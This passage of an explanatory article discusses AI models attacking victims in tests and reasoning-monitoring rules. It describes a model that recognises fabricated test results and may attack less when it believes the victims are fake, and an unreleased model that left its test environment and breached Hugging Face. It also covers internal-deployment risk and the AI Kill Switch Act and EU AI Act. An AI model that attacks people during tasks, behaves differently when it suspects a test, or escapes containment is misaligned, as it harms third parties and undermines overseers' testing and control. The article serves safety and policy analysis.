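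A test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is if the model suspects the test is fake. In 89% of its runs, Astra correctly concluded that its results were fabricated, and it may attack less often when it believes the victims are real. GPT-5.5's 0% attack rate is less reassuring than it looks, because the model held back mostly for practical reasons and might attack if the obstacles were smaller.

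### Does keeping a model internal make it safer?

OpenAI has treated internal use as dangerous in itself. On 20 July it described pausing another unreleased model that had left its test environment and posted on GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Maundrill (2026) reports in *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* that OpenAI suspended internal work on Astra in August until it had stricter security. When OpenAI trains or tests a model with access to tools, it now requires monitoring of the model's reasoning if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

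On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many staff at both companies no longer thought their strongest internal models could be released safely. These models were reportedly far more powerful than the companies' public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

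Anthropic earns money from releases, so this argument suits it, but the July incidents support it. Keeping a model internal mostly protects against misuse by outsiders, who would then have to steal the weights or a login. It does much less about a model that attacks somebody in the course of its work. For that danger,

expected attacks = number of tasks × chance of an attack per task

A developer that keeps a model internal still has to guard it, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a developer gives an unguarded model 1 million internal tasks and 1 in 100,000 leads to an attack, for a total of 10 attacks. If the developer instead releases the model with safeguards that make an attack 100 times less likely per task, and the public gives it 100 million tasks, the expected number is again 10. If it keeps the model internal and applies the same safeguards, the expected number falls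 to 0.1. Outside defenders also can't use an internal model, and fewer people can notice when it misbehaves.

Governments have begun to examine how developers handle these models. Two members of the US Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that the bill cites the Hugging Face break-in. The bill would require large developers to be able to throttle their systems. The Next Web reported in October that the European Commission had asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Since 2 August, the EU's AI Act has allowed the Commission to restrict a general-purpose model's access to the market and to fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever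 is higher.

Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption puts such testing outside the Commission's authority. The exemption covers research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing "in real world conditions". It seems to fit OpenAI's research model best, since OpenAI never planned to sell it. But the Commission could argue that even a test of that model took place in real-world conditions once it reached Hugging Face, and OpenAI could respond that it never intended to test anything outside its own systems. If the companies' reading prevails, the Act would do little to regulate the internal-only models that their staff are now debating.
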